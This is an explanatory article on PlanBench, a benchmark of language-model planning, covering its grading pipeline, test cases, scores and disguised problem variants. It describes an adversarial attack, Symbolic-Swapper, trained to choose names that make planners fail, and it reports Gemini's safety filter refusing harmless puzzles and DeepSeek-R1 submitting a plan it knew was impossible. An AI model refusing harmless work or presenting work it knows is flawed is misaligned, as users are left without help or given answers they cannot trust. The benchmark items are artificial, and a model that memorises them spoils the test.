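# PlanBench: a benchmark of planning and reasoning about change for large language models

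## How PlanBench builds and grades a planning problem

PlanBench measures how well large language models can plan and work out what follows from a sequence of actions. It consists of short puzzles about rearranging stacks of blocks or moving packages between cities. One program generates the puzzles in bulk and another marks the answers. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University built the benchmark.

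Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues released the first version as a preprint, *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*, on 21 June 2022. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on seven kinds of question about blocks. A version with the same title followed at a workshop of NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference, and its abstract on the conference's page adds results for InstructGPT-3, a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, and for the open model BLOOM. Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues (2023) gave the benchmark its present name and added the package puzzles and an eighth kind of question in *PlanBench*, published in the Datasets and Benchmarks track of NeurIPS 2023.

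In 2022, researchers were citing language models' high scores on school arithmetic problems, yes-or-no general-knowledge questions and toy tasks, such as following a coin through a series of flips, as evidence that the models could reason. Valmeekam and colleagues thought these tasks were too simple to support that conclusion. By 2023, their main concern was memory. Most claims that language models could plan rested on common-sense tasks, where they argued it is hard to tell planning from retrieval. For example, if a model lists sensible steps for making tea, its training text may have contained hundreds of such lists. Memorized answers are less likely to help with a puzzle that has random starting and goal positions and states its rules in the question. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis had already probed GPT-3's common sense with a set of example questions, but the Arizona researchers wanted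 a large supply of questions and a mechanical way to grade every answer, so that grading wouldn't depend on opinion.

### Planning problems and PDDL

The puzzles are classical planning problems, the most basic kind that planning researchers study. The starting state and the result of every action are certain. Valmeekam and colleagues write each problem as P = ⟨D, I, G⟩, where D is the domain, I the starting state and G the goal. The domain defines the rules shared by a family of problems, which are the kinds of facts that can be true or false and the actions that change them. An instance is a single problem in a domain, with its own objects, starting state and goal. A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if every action is possible at the point where it occurs and the goal holds at the end, and it is optimal if no other valid plan has a lower cost.

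Researchers usually write these problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. In Blocksworld, the simpler of PlanBench's two original domains, one hand rearranges colored blocks on a table, one block at a time. In PDDL, picking up a block looks like this, with ?x standing for any block:

```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (arm-empty) (on-table ?x) (clear ?x))
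  :effect (and (holding ?x)
               (not (arm-empty)) (not (on-table ?x)) (not (clear ?x))))
```

The preconditions are the facts that must hold before the action. The hand must be empty, and the block must be on the table and "clear", meaning that nothing sits on it and the hand is not holding it. The action has one add effect, a fact that becomes true, which is that the hand holds the block. The facts under "not" are its delete effects, which stop being true. A state s is the set of facts that hold. An action with preconditions pre, add effects add and delete effects del is possible only when pre ⊆ s, and it leads to the state (s \ del) ∪ add. All other facts stay the same. Blocksworld has three other actions: putting a held block on the table, stacking it on a clear block, and unstacking a clear block from the one beneath it.

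In Logistics, the other domain, trucks carry packages between locations in the same city and airplanes carry them between cities. Each city has one truck and one location that serves as an airport. A package going to another city may therefore need a truck, then an airplane, then another truck, and it must be unloaded and reloaded at each change.

Both domains come from the International Planning Competition, a recurring contest in which researchers run their planning programs on common problems. Drew McDermott of Yale ran the first in 1998, according to the list of past contests in *The International Planning Competition 2023*, from ICAPS, the field's main conference. The organizers of the 2023 contest aimed, among other things, to provide new benchmark problems. *AIPS Competitions*, a 2002 account of the 1998 and 2000 contests, reports that Logistics featured in both and Blocksworld in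 2000. McDermott also set problems in a logistics domain that he had disguised with meaningless names, a technique PlanBench's designers later used. Borrowing from the competition gave them domains with exact rules and mature software. Ordinary planning programs easily solve these problems at the sizes PlanBench uses, so intractability cannot explain a language model's failure on them.

### From random instance to verdict

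According to Seipp, Torralba and Hoffmann's *PDDL Generators*, the competition's generator makes a Blocksworld problem by drawing two random arrangements of blocks. One becomes the starting state, and only the facts about which block is on which are kept from the other, as the goal. For Logistics, the generator places each truck at random within its city and each airplane at a random airport, then picks a random origin and destination for each package. The Arizona group added its own filters to these generators and set a default limit of five blocks, according to the copy of the code's instructions in *PlanBench*, an entry in Ecosyste.ms' index of open software.

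The instance then goes to Fast Downward, a classical planner that searches for plans from a PDDL description. Its plans are used as the solved examples given to the language model. They also establish the lowest possible cost for the test case in which the model must find a lowest-cost plan.

Next, a translator turns the PDDL into English by filling in templates. Each kind of fact and each action has its own template, and each object has an everyday name, so (on-table c) becomes "the orange block is on the table". The translator joins these phrases into stilted but unambiguous descriptions of whole states and plans.

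The prompt given to the model opens with the rules of the domain in English. People write these rules by hand and can leave gaps. The 2022 rules did not include a statement that a block stops being clear once another block is on top of it. A careful reader could infer this from the definition of "clear", but Valmeekam and colleagues added the statement in 2023. The prompt then gives one solved problem, with its starting state, goal, plan and a tag marking the end of the plan, followed by the new problem with its plan left blank. A prompt with one solved example is called a one-shot prompt. By default, the example is the previous instance in the set.

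The model fills in the blank. A parser then translates each line of the answer back into PDDL, either by matching it against the templates or by taking the verb as the action and the nouns as its objects. "Unstack the yellow block from on top of the orange block" becomes (unstack yellow orange). The tag at the end helps the parser separate the plan from any commentary around it. VAL, a plan validator, then applies the actions one by one from the starting state. It rejects the plan if an action's preconditions do not hold when it is reached, or if any part of the goal is still false after the last action.

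The planner, the validator and the code that assembles each kind of question all work on PDDL, so they can be reused for every domain. A new domain needs a PDDL file with its rules, a supply of instances, and a translator. According to the instructions in Ecosyste.ms, the translator consists of an English introduction to the rules, a second introduction that gives each action a cost, a template for each action and each kind of fact, names for the objects, and some extra code for phrases that the templates cannot handle. Adding a domain therefore takes a modest amount of work. The group later added a third domain, Depots, for every test case except plan generalization, which needs instances with a special structure.

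### Four blocks, worked through

Valmeekam and colleagues print one complete prompt together with GPT-4's answer. The problem has four blocks. Red is on blue, yellow is on orange, and blue and orange are on the table. The goal is to have orange on red. Fast Downward's plan has four steps:

| Action | Hand afterwards | Stacks afterwards, bottom to top |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | empty | blue, red / orange, yellow |
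| unstack yellow from orange | yellow | blue, red / orange |
| put down yellow | empty | blue, red / orange / yellow |
| pick up orange | orange | blue, red / yellow |
| stack orange on red | empty | blue, red, orange / yellow |

No shorter plan exists, because both orange and yellow have to move, yellow first, and each move takes two actions, one to lift the block and one to set it down. VAL would reject a plan that began with "pick up orange", because orange is not clear while yellow sits on it.

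GPT-4's plan has six steps. It starts in the same way, by moving yellow to the table. Next it unstacks red from blue and puts red on the table too, which leaves all four blocks side by side. Then it picks up orange and stacks it on red. Moving red was unnecessary, since it was already clear and could have stayed on blue. But every action is possible when its turn comes, and orange ends up on red, so the plan is valid and counts as correct. The same plan would have failed if the task had been to find an optimal one.

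Both plans pass because the generator makes a goal from a random state but discards the facts about which blocks stand on the table. If no filter altered this instance, its random state had orange on red and every other block on the table, which is where GPT-4's plan ends. The four-step plan leaves red on blue, so it would fail if the goal had kept those facts.

Valmeekam and colleagues show that GPT-3, given the same problem in 2022, produced the four-step plan. This doesn't establish that GPT-3 was the better planner, because it could have adapted the plan from the solved example just before the problem. In that example, blue sits on orange and the goal is orange on blue. The plan unstacks blue, puts it down, picks up orange and stacks it on blue. Changing three color words in that plan gives the optimal answer to the new problem. A model can solve a single small instance by copying as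 well as by searching, which is one reason to test hundreds of them.

### The size of the set and the limits of exact grading

The 2022 version had 500 Blocksworld instances for each test. The 2023 release has 600 for Blocksworld and 285 for Logistics, with varying numbers of objects and optimal plan lengths, plus a separate batch of 500 Blocksworld instances for plan generalization. Valmeekam and colleagues put the total at about 26,250 prompts. PlanBench reuses the same instances for several kinds of question and presents each domain in three wordings, the original and two disguised versions. One of the eight test cases comes in three forms, which makes ten tasks. For each wording, Blocksworld has nine tasks with 600 instances and one with 500, or 5,900 prompts, and Logistics has ten tasks with 285 instances, or 2,850 prompts. Across the three wordings, this comes to 26,250 prompts.

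VAL accepts any plan that works, however roundabout, and grades consistently, which nobody could do by hand for that many answers. A fixed answer key would reject valid plans, because most planning problems have many. Blocksworld problems have infinitely many, because the hand can always pick up a block and put it back before continuing. A key containing only Fast Downward's plan would have rejected GPT-4's valid plan for the four-block problem. Researchers who suspect that a model saw the published instances during training can use the generators to produce new ones and grade them the same way.

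PlanBench gives no partial credit. A ten-step plan that goes wrong at the last step scores zero, and so does gibberish. Two models with the same score may therefore differ a good deal in how close their failed plans came to being correct. In 2022, Valmeekam and colleagues planned a measure that would give credit for partly correct plans, and the 2023 paper still listed such a measure as a future improvement.

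The grade also depends on the parser, because VAL checks the plan the parser extracts, not the model's original text. A model that described a valid plan in a paragraph, rather than one action to a line, could get no credit because of its formatting. The 2022 version left an instance out of the evaluation if the end tag was missing or the parser could find no plan. The 2023 version counted an answer as wrong if the parser could not reasonably extract a plan from it. The older rule inflates the score of a model that often produces unreadable text, since its worst answers aren't counted, while the newer one can lower a model's score because of its layout. It is unclear how much the change mattered. All the published 2022 scores are out of the full 500, so the older rule may have removed few answers or none. Still, comparing a 2022 score with a later one means comparing different marking rules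 as well as different models.

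## The eight test cases and the first results

PlanBench has eight kinds of question, called test cases. Valmeekam and colleagues regard only plan generation and cost-optimal planning as actual planning. They describe the other six as simpler auxiliary tasks, such as checking a finished plan or adapting an old one. Many of the printed prompts use the four-block problem described above, in which red starts on blue, yellow starts on orange, and the goal is to have orange on red.

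### Making a plan

In plan generation, the basic task from the four-block example, the model writes a plan for a new problem, and any valid plan counts as correct.

Cost-optimal planning gives each action a cost. In Blocksworld every action takes one minute, and the prompt asks for the plan that takes the least time. Only an optimal plan passes. GPT-4 gave the same six-step plan for the four-block problem as it had under the ordinary prompt, and it correctly stated that the plan would take six minutes. The plan failed because the problem can be solved in four minutes.

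In Logistics, loading or unloading a package takes one minute, driving a truck takes two and flying an airplane takes five. The solved example that Valmeekam and colleagues print for this domain gives the wrong total time. The plan is to fly an airplane to another city, load a package, fly back and unload it, which takes 5 + 1 + 5 + 1 = 12 minutes. The prompt gives the total as 4 minutes, which is the number of actions. In Blocksworld, the number of minutes always equals the number of actions, so the same mistake would have no effect. In Logistics, it could lead a model to minimize actions instead of minutes.

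### Checking a plan and predicting its result

Plan verification is the test case the group added in 2023. The prompt shows three solved examples: a valid plan, a plan that runs but misses part of the goal, and a plan with an impossible step. The model then gets a new problem with a plan and must judge whether the plan is valid. If it isn't, the model must also name the missing part of the goal, or the failing step and its unmet preconditions. One printed question uses the optimal plan for the four-block problem without its last step. GPT-4 correctly answered that the plan was invalid because the orange block was not on the red block.

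In another test case, the model must work out the state of the world after a series of actions. In June 2022, Valmeekam and colleagues tested this with a yes-or-no question about a single fact, such as whether blue was on orange, and published no overall score. In the 2023 version, the model must list every fact that holds at the end, and the list must match the true state exactly. In the printed example, the only action is to lift yellow off orange. GPT-4 listed all six correct facts, but its answer was wrong because it added a seventh, that blue was clear, even though its own list also had red sitting on blue.

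### Reusing the example's plan

Goal reformulation shows a problem with its plan and then poses the same problem with the goal stated differently. It comes in three variants:

- **Shuffled:** the facts in the goal appear in a new order. If the goal has only one fact, as in the example printed in 2022, the new problem is identical to the old one.
- **Full to partial:** the example's goal describes the entire final state, and the new goal mentions only part of it.
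- **Partial to full:** the example's goal mentions part of the final state, and the new goal describes all of it.

The example's plan solves the new problem in every variant, so a model can pass by copying it. On the partial-to-full question printed in the paper, GPT-3 copied the four correct actions but failed because it then added four more. The first extra action was to lift the red block off the orange one, but the red block was on the table.

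Plan reuse requires copying only the beginning of a plan. The new problem has the same starting state as the example, and its goal is a state that the example's plan passes through. In the case shown in the paper, the goal is the state just after the hand lifts the blue block off the orange one, so one action is enough. Copying the whole plan would fail, because the goal must hold at the end. GPT-3 wrote four actions, and the first was to lift the blue block off the red one, though it had never been there.

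Plan generalization tests whether a model can learn a procedure from an example and apply it to a new problem. The same program, which may contain loops and conditions, can solve both. In the printed Blocksworld prompt, all the blocks start on the table and the goal is to build one tower, so the procedure is to work from the bottom up. The example has eight blocks and the new problem has seven. The goal lists which block goes on which, in a jumbled order.

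GPT-3 stacked the blocks in exactly the order the goal listed them. It put red on blue and then tried to pick up blue, which now had red on top. GPT-4's plan also followed the list, except that it swapped the first two stackings and the last two. The first swap avoided GPT-3's mistake, but GPT-4 still put blue on silver before silver was in place, so it could not pick silver up later. Neither model followed the example in building the tower from the bottom up.

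### Replanning after an accident

In replanning, something goes wrong partway through a plan and the model must write a new plan from the changed state. For Blocksworld, the software runs the original plan to a random point at which the hand holds a block, then places that block on some other clear block, leaving the hand empty. In one of the Logistics examples, an airplane lands and the package it was carrying is back at its origin. An answer is correct if it reaches the original goal from the new state.

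The example printed in 2022 starts from the four-block problem and its optimal plan. After the third step, the hand is holding the orange block. The accident then puts the orange block on the red one, which already meets the goal, so the reference answer is an empty plan. GPT-3 instead wrote a plan to lift orange off red, put it down, and stack it on yellow. The first action undoes the goal, and the last is impossible because the hand is empty by then.

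GPT-3's first action also appears in the solved example, where the same kind of accident put the orange block on the red one. The goal in that example was to have orange on blue, so lifting orange off red was the right first step. In 2023, GPT-4 was given the same question as GPT-3 and answered that no further actions were needed.

A model can pass every Blocksworld replanning question by lifting the misplaced block again and then copying the rest of the old plan. Lifting the block always restores the state before the accident, so the remaining actions work as intended. This holds even in the 2022 example, where lifting the orange block off the red one and stacking it straight back is pointless but valid. The solved example uses the same method. The ease of this method supports the designers' decision to class replanning as an auxiliary task.

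### The scores

The table gives the percentage of Blocksworld questions that each model answered correctly, calculated from the published counts. The 2022 percentages are based on 500 questions and the 2023 percentages on 600, except for plan generalization in 2023, which used 500.

| Test case | GPT-3 (2022) | InstructGPT-3 (2022) | InstructGPT-3 (2023) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan generation | 0.6 | 5.0 | 6.8 | 34.3 |
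| Cost-optimal planning | 0.2 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 33.0 |
| Plan verification | – | – | 12.0 | 58.7 |
| Predicting a plan's result | – | – | 0.7 | 31.8 |
| Replanning | 0.0 | 4.8 | 6.7 | 48.2 |
| Plan generalization | 6.6 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 28.2 |
| Plan reuse | 0.0 | 14.4 | 17.0 | 65.3 |
| Reformulation: shuffled | 77.4 | 76.8 | 77.8 | 76.8 |
| Reformulation: full to partial | 69.2 | 76.0 | 77.8 | 87.0 |
| Reformulation: partial to full | 22.0 | 60.2 | 60.5 | 58.0 |

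Between 2022 and 2023 the group changed the instances, the wording of the rules and the treatment of unreadable answers. The group tested InstructGPT-3 on both versions, and each of its scores changed by less than three percentage points. The changes therefore explain little of the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4. GPT-3's replanning score is less certain, because the June 2022 paper reports 0 out of 500, while a later version from the same year reports 28 out of 500, or 5.6%, with every other GPT-3 score unchanged.

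The later version also covers BLOOM, which took about 36 hours to run 100 instances, while GPT-3 took half an hour to run 500. BLOOM solved 1 of 200 plan-generation problems. It scored 21%, 9% and 5% on the three reformulation variants, with 100 instances each, so it often failed even when it only had to copy a plan.

GPT-3 and InstructGPT-3 did best where copying the example's plan was enough. GPT-3 got 77.4% on shuffled goals and less than 1% on new problems. It got 22% on the partial-to-full variant, where the plan in the prompt was still the correct answer and only the length of the goal had changed, which suggests that even its copying was unreliable.

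GPT-4 solved five times as many new problems as InstructGPT-3 but was no better at two of the reformulation variants. InstructGPT-3 led by 6 questions out of 600 on shuffled goals and by 15 on partial-to-full goals, margins small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 may have done poorly on these variants because it more often wrote its own plan instead of copying one. With a full goal, such a plan fails if it leaves any block in a different place, as GPT-4's six-step answer to the four-block problem would have done.

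A companion study, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), tested other prompts on the same 600 Blocksworld problems. GPT-4 solved 206 with a solved example in the prompt and 210 without one, so its score on new problems did not depend on having a plan to copy. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, solved 37 with the example and 8 without it.

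The researchers also tried a form of chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before or alongside the answer. The example in the prompt listed the state before each action, explained why the action was possible, and gave the state afterwards. GPT-4 solved 214 problems this way, hardly more than before. When the researchers gave it the rules and problems in PDDL instead of English, it solved 75 with an example and 106 without one.

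The companion study offers more evidence that InstructGPT-3 relied on the example, though this evidence is weaker than it looks. When the researchers took problems that the model had solved and swapped in a different example, it got some of them wrong. Because the retest included only problems it had already solved, its score could not rise, and some decline was likely whatever the cause.

Fine-tuning helped more. After Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on 1,000 Blocksworld problems and their plans, none from the test set, it solved 122 of the 600 test problems, up from 6. They call the effect limited, and the model still failed on about four in five problems. But a twentyfold increase from a small training set also shows that GPT-3's score before fine-tuning was a poor guide to what it could learn to do.

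Logistics was harder. On a set of 200 problems, GPT-4 solved 14% with an example and 7.5% without one.

### How GPT-4's plans failed

A plan can fail because of a single mistake or because it has little to do with the goal. To tell these cases apart, Valmeekam and colleagues regraded GPT-4's Blocksworld plans under looser rules. One version ignored preconditions, so every action was possible at any time. Another ignored delete effects, so a fact, once true, stayed true. A third ignored both.

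Under the third version, a plan passes if each fact in the goal is either true at the start or added by some action. The order of the actions no longer matters. GPT-4's failed plan for the seven-block tower would pass, because it contains every stacking action the goal requires. About 39% of GPT-4's plans still failed. If the goal is to have orange on red, and orange starts somewhere else, a plan fails this test only if it never stacks orange on red. The failed plans were therefore missing an action that the model could have read directly from the goal.

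About a third of GPT-4's plans were valid under the normal rules. Roughly another quarter contained the necessary actions but put them in an impossible order or undid their own work. GPT-4 could fix many such errors when VAL, a program that checks plans, pointed them out. The researchers took 50 Blocksworld problems that GPT-4 had failed and sent it VAL's error messages for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 reached a valid plan for 41 of them, after an average of 3.7 rounds. Because VAL did the checking, this result is better evidence of GPT-4's usefulness as a source of candidate plans than of its ability to plan alone.

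Valmeekam and colleagues also compared the optimal plan lengths for all the Blocksworld problems with those for the problems GPT-4 solved. Problems with shorter solutions were not reliably easier for it. They argue that this is expected because a language model predicts the next piece of text in the same way whether the problem is easy or hard. This argument is incomplete, because if a model has some chance of error at each step, it should fail more often on longer plans, however it chooses the steps. The finding also comes from comparing two charts of problems with only three to five blocks, a narrow range for detecting an effect of length.

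### People on the same problems

The designers had assumed that people find Blocksworld easy. In 2022 they tested this by asking 50 people, recruited through the online platform Prolific, to solve one randomly chosen problem each. Participants read the same rules as the models and worked through an example first. They wrote a plan in their own words, then translated it by choosing actions from a list so that software could grade it. They earned $8.12 an hour, plus a 50-cent bonus that was doubled if the plan was valid and lost otherwise.

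Of the 50 people, 39 (78%) produced a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were optimal, although nobody had asked for the shortest one. All 11 invalid plans contained an impossible action. It is unclear which set of problems people saw. The 2022 paper says the problems came from the original set of 500, while the companion study gives identical results but says the problems came from the later set of 600.

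With only 50 participants, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 87%. In a second experiment, 39 of 49 people working without help succeeded, a similar rate of 80%. Another 48 people saw a plan suggested by GPT-4, and 33 of them (69%) succeeded. The difference was not statistically significant. Two people in the second group submitted an incorrect plan that GPT-4 had suggested.

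People therefore did more than twice as well as GPT-4, though under easier conditions. The instructions recommended pen and paper, and participants could revise a plan before submitting it, while GPT-4 normally had to write its plan directly. The study tested people only on plan generation, so there is no human score for the other seven test cases. Language models later closed much of the gap. *LLMs Still Can’t Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports that the best model without special training to reason at length before answering solved 62.6% of the same 600 problems when given no solved example.

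## Disguised problems and the question of planning or recall

A model might score well on Blocksworld while hardly using the rules stated in the prompt. The prompt also contains words such as "block", "stack" and "on top of", which often occur together in ordinary text, so the model could write valid plans because it has learned which phrases tend to follow which. To test this, Valmeekam and colleagues reworded their problems without changing the rules. They note in the companion study that McDermott's disguised problems in the 1998 competition were similarly meant to check that the competing programs did not depend on built-in knowledge of particular domains.

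### The same problem in other words

In Mystery Blocksworld, misleading English words replace the names of the actions and facts. Picking up a block becomes "attack":

| | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| Action | pick up x | attack x |
| True beforehand | x is clear, x is on the table, the hand is empty | province x, planet x, harmony |
| Becomes true | the hand holds x | pain x |
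| Becomes false | x is clear, x is on the table, the hand is empty | province x, planet x, harmony |

"Unstack" becomes "feast", "put down" becomes "succumb", "stack" becomes "overcome", and a block that sits on another "craves" it. The colored blocks become objects a, b, c and d. At the start of the four-block problem, object a craves object b and object d craves object c. The goal is for c to crave a. The optimal plan is to feast d from c, succumb d, attack c, and overcome c from a. These are the same steps that move the yellow block to the table and the orange block onto the red one.

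The disguise is a one-to-one renaming, f. An action's preconditions hold in one wording exactly when they hold in the other, since pre ⊆ s if and only if f(pre) ⊆ f(s). The next state matches too, because f((s \ del) ∪ add) = (f(s) \ f(del)) ∪ f(add). Applying this to each action in turn shows that a plan is valid in one wording exactly when its renamed version is valid in the other. A classical planner uses names only to tell one thing from another, so the change does not affect it. Fast Downward solved all 600 problems in every wording, in an average of 0.265 seconds each, according to *LLMs Still Can’t Plan; Can LRMs?*

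Randomized Mystery Blocksworld uses random strings instead of words. In one version, "pick up" is u64y1a9apusmslxb and "on the table" is af9tse23ljclsqad. Random strings and the misleading words in Mystery Blocksworld both remove the help that familiar words give, but the misleading words also suggest false connections. For example, "overcome c from a" sounds like taking something away, though it means putting c on a. Misleading words can also cause failures unrelated to planning. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered none of the Mystery prompts because its safety filter flagged a medium probability of dangerous content.

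### The collapse in 2023

GPT-4 solved 34.3% of the plain problems, but only 26 of 600 (4.3%) when they were disguised with misleading words and 12 (2%) when they were disguised with random strings. Those prompts included a solved example in the same disguise. Without one, GPT-4 solved one problem with misleading words and none with random strings. InstructGPT-3 solved 41 plain problems, 14 with misleading words and 6 with random strings. The PlanBench paper gives the 14 as 0.23%, a misprint for the 2.3% given in the companion study. GPT-3.5 solved nothing in either disguise and usually answered that the problem had no solution.

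GPT-4 did slightly worse with random strings than with misleading words. Random strings carry no false associations, so the loss of the familiar words probably hurt its performance more than the meanings of the new ones did.

The English prompts, however, differ in more than vocabulary. The plain version explains the rules in everyday sentences, while the Mystery version lists the facts that each action requires and changes. In PDDL, only the names differ, and Valmeekam and colleagues found that changing them was enough to cause a large drop. The number of problems GPT-4 solved fell from 106 to 3 without an example, and from 75 to 17 with one.

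The companion study offers a rough check on whether the disguised plans were near misses, which these scores alone cannot show. The researchers passed GPT-4's plans to LPG, a planner that starts from a draft plan and repairs its flaws. In plain Blocksworld, LPG needed 8.9 search steps on average with GPT-4's draft and 15.8 with an empty one. In Mystery Blocksworld, it needed 16.1 steps with GPT-4's draft, slightly more than with an empty one. Given error messages from VAL, GPT-4 repaired most of its failed plans in plain Blocksworld but only 5 of 50 in the Mystery version.

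### Ten models in 2024

By September 2024, newer models had become much better at plain Blocksworld. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, the Arizona group tested ten models that had no special reasoning training. The table gives the number of problems each model solved out of 600, or out of 500 for Gemini 1 Pro in the Mystery version.

| Model | Plain, one-shot | Plain, zero-shot | Mystery, one-shot | Mystery, zero-shot |
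|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 284 | 376 | 21 | 5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 289 | 356 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 346 | 329 | 19 | 0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 138 | 241 | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 170 | 213 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 206 | 210 | 26 | 1 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 76 | 205 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 101 | 143 | – | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 49 | 53 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 68 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

LLaMA 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, scored highest on the plain problems, at 62.6%. No model reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld, where GPT-4's 2023 result was still the highest. Progress on the plain problems had not carried over to the disguised ones. Claude 3 Opus solved 146 more plain problems than GPT-4 when neither was given an example. On the Mystery problems, when both were given an example, it solved only 8 and GPT-4 solved 26.

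On the plain problems, eight of the ten models did better without a solved example, and LLaMA 3 70B solved nearly three times as many without one. On the Mystery problems, almost all the successes came when models were given an example, and some of those may have come from copying the example's plan with a few letters changed.

### The argument for retrieval

The Arizona group concluded that these models retrieve plans instead of working them out. Their argument has four steps:

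1. A disguised problem has the same solutions as the original, and the prompt states its rules.
2. A system that worked out its plans from the rules would therefore do equally well on both.
3. The models solve many of the original problems and almost none of the disguised ones.
4. Their success on the originals must therefore depend on patterns they have learned for the familiar words, which is not planning.

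The researchers call this "approximate retrieval", meaning that a model assembles an answer from pieces that resemble its training text, not that it has stored the exact answer. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) made an exception for OpenAI's o1, which solved about half of the Mystery problems, and described it as an "approximate reasoner".

The results strongly support the third step, but the second is open to doubt. The second step holds for a classical planner, which doesn't have to interpret words, but a person who can plan well might still lose track of which objects have "province" and which have "pain". The group's human study used only plain Blocksworld, so it didn't measure how much the disguise alone lowers human scores.

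The results also don't establish the fourth step. A model could use familiar words to represent the problem accurately and then search for a plan using that representation. Its score would fall sharply without those words, even though it had been planning when it had them.

### Is a disguised problem just harder to read?

If the trouble lies in reading the prompt, explaining the strange words should remove most of it. To test this, the researchers gave GPT-4 a translation key. They stated the rules in the Mystery wording, then suggested thinking of the objects as blocks that one hand stacks on a table. They also translated every fact and action, so that "harmony", for example, was given as a codeword for an empty hand. GPT-4 could work in ordinary terms but had to answer in the Mystery ones.

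Language models translate well, and GPT-4 could solve about a third of the plain problems. The researchers therefore expected the key to the disguised words to close much of the gap if GPT-4 could combine the two skills. The key raised the score only to 10%, which is good evidence against the idea that GPT-4 failed merely because it didn't know what the words meant.

This result is weaker evidence that GPT-4 could not plan. With the key, GPT-4 had to translate the problem, solve it and translate the plan back, and a mistake at any stage would make the answer wrong. The experiment did not measure these stages separately. The prompt also presented the key as optional, so GPT-4 may not have used it consistently. The size of the improvement is uncertain too. The printed prompt has no solved example, and if the test used none, the 10% should be compared with GPT-4's single success in 600, which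 makes it a large gain.

An earlier result also suggests that keeping track of unfamiliar facts was part of the difficulty. When the solved example listed the state before and after each action, GPT-4's score on the Mystery problems rose from 26 to 54, while its score on the plain ones hardly changed.

In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) replaced a growing share of the action and fact names in 40 Blocksworld problems with meaningless ones. They gave the problems in PDDL to Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, and told it to reason through the changes of state. The model solved 67.5% of the problems with the original names, 47.5% with half the names replaced and 40% with all of them replaced. It always attempted a plan, but more of its plans contained malformed or impossible actions as more names were replaced.

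Because the problems stayed the same, the new names must have caused the decline. But the model kept more than half of its original score, whereas the models in the 2024 table lost nearly all of theirs. The two results are hard to compare directly because many of the problems in this study were very easy. Half of the 126 solvable problems that Debnath and colleagues generated needed at most four actions, and 15 needed none. Even so, a complete change of names does not always reduce the score of a model without special reasoning training to almost zero.

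### Disguises designed to defeat a model

PlanBench's designers chose their misleading words by hand. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) trained a model to find more damaging ones. Their system, Symbolic-Swapper, is a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, which is small by current standards. It reads a description of a planning task and proposes a new name for every action, fact and object.

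The researchers first trained Symbolic-Swapper on 500 sets of names that had already caused many failures, then continued with reinforcement learning. In each round it proposed several sets of names, and a reasoning model from DeepSeek tried to solve a problem that used them. Symbolic-Swapper earned a reward when the resulting plan failed, and a smaller one for choosing names far in meaning from the originals. Another model read the failed reasoning and wrote hints about which names had caused confusion. A conventional solver checked that every disguised problem still had a solution.

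Obadinma and Zhu then tested four reasoning models on PlanBench's Blocksworld and on two simple tasks in which an agent moves around a grid. They used 250 problems for each condition. These are the percentages of Blocksworld problems that the models solved without an example:

| Model | Original names | Random English words | Names from untrained Llama | Names from Symbolic-Swapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
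| DeepSeek-R1 | 89 | 56 | 55 | 33 |
| o4-mini | 92 | 44 | 72 | 40 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 91 | 28 | 48 | 22 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93 | 21 | 41 | 12 |

Symbolic-Swapper caused the largest drop for every model, including three it had never trained against in any form. On Blocksworld, though, replacing the names with random English words caused most of the drop. Symbolic-Swapper lowered o4-mini's score by only four points more than random words did. Training the attack made more difference in a grid task that requires fetching a key and unlocking a door. DeepSeek-R1 solved 83% of those problems with the original names, 73% with random words and 14% with Symbolic-Swapper's names.

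Letting models revise failed plans with feedback from a verifier reduced the drop in accuracy in some cases. With this help, DeepSeek-R1 solved 76% of the Blocksworld problems that used Symbolic-Swapper's names, but o4-mini solved only 44%.

Some of the invented names are hard to tell apart, such as "improvisationalfurnacehypnoticsuggests" and "improvisationalplatorimshotmajestically". In one printed failure with these names, DeepSeek-R1 wrote, "Perhaps the objects are not what I think." It then submitted a plan even though it had noticed that the first action was impossible. The length of the names alone does not explain such failures. In one of the grid tasks, the names on which DeepSeek-R1 failed most often were shorter on average than those on which it rarely failed.

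Obadinma and Zhu also asked the models to guess the ordinary meaning of each name from the rules, then rewrote the problems with these guesses and tested the models again. On Blocksworld, DeepSeek-R1 rose from 33% to 55% and o4-mini from 40% to 64%, although an automatic judge accepted only about half of the guessed names. In the simpler grid task, o4-mini rose from 60% to 98%. The disguised prompt already contained all the information for the guesses, so the models had failed on many problems that they could solve after a separate translation step.

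This weakens the argument that a low score on disguised problems shows an inability to plan. GPT-4 may likewise have failed with the translation key because it had to translate and plan in one answer, though nobody has run the two-step test on it. Defenders of the retrieval account can reply that translation only restores the words that trigger remembered plans. But to guess those words, a model must first work out from the rules what each name does, or recognize a familiar domain by its structure. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro recognizes Blocksworld behind random strings, so even a high score on a disguised problem does not rule out recall.

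## Reasoning models and PlanBench's use since 2024

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini. Both were reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The Arizona group had been running each new model on a fixed set of 600 Blocksworld problems and had results for these two about a week after their release.

### o1 on the original problems

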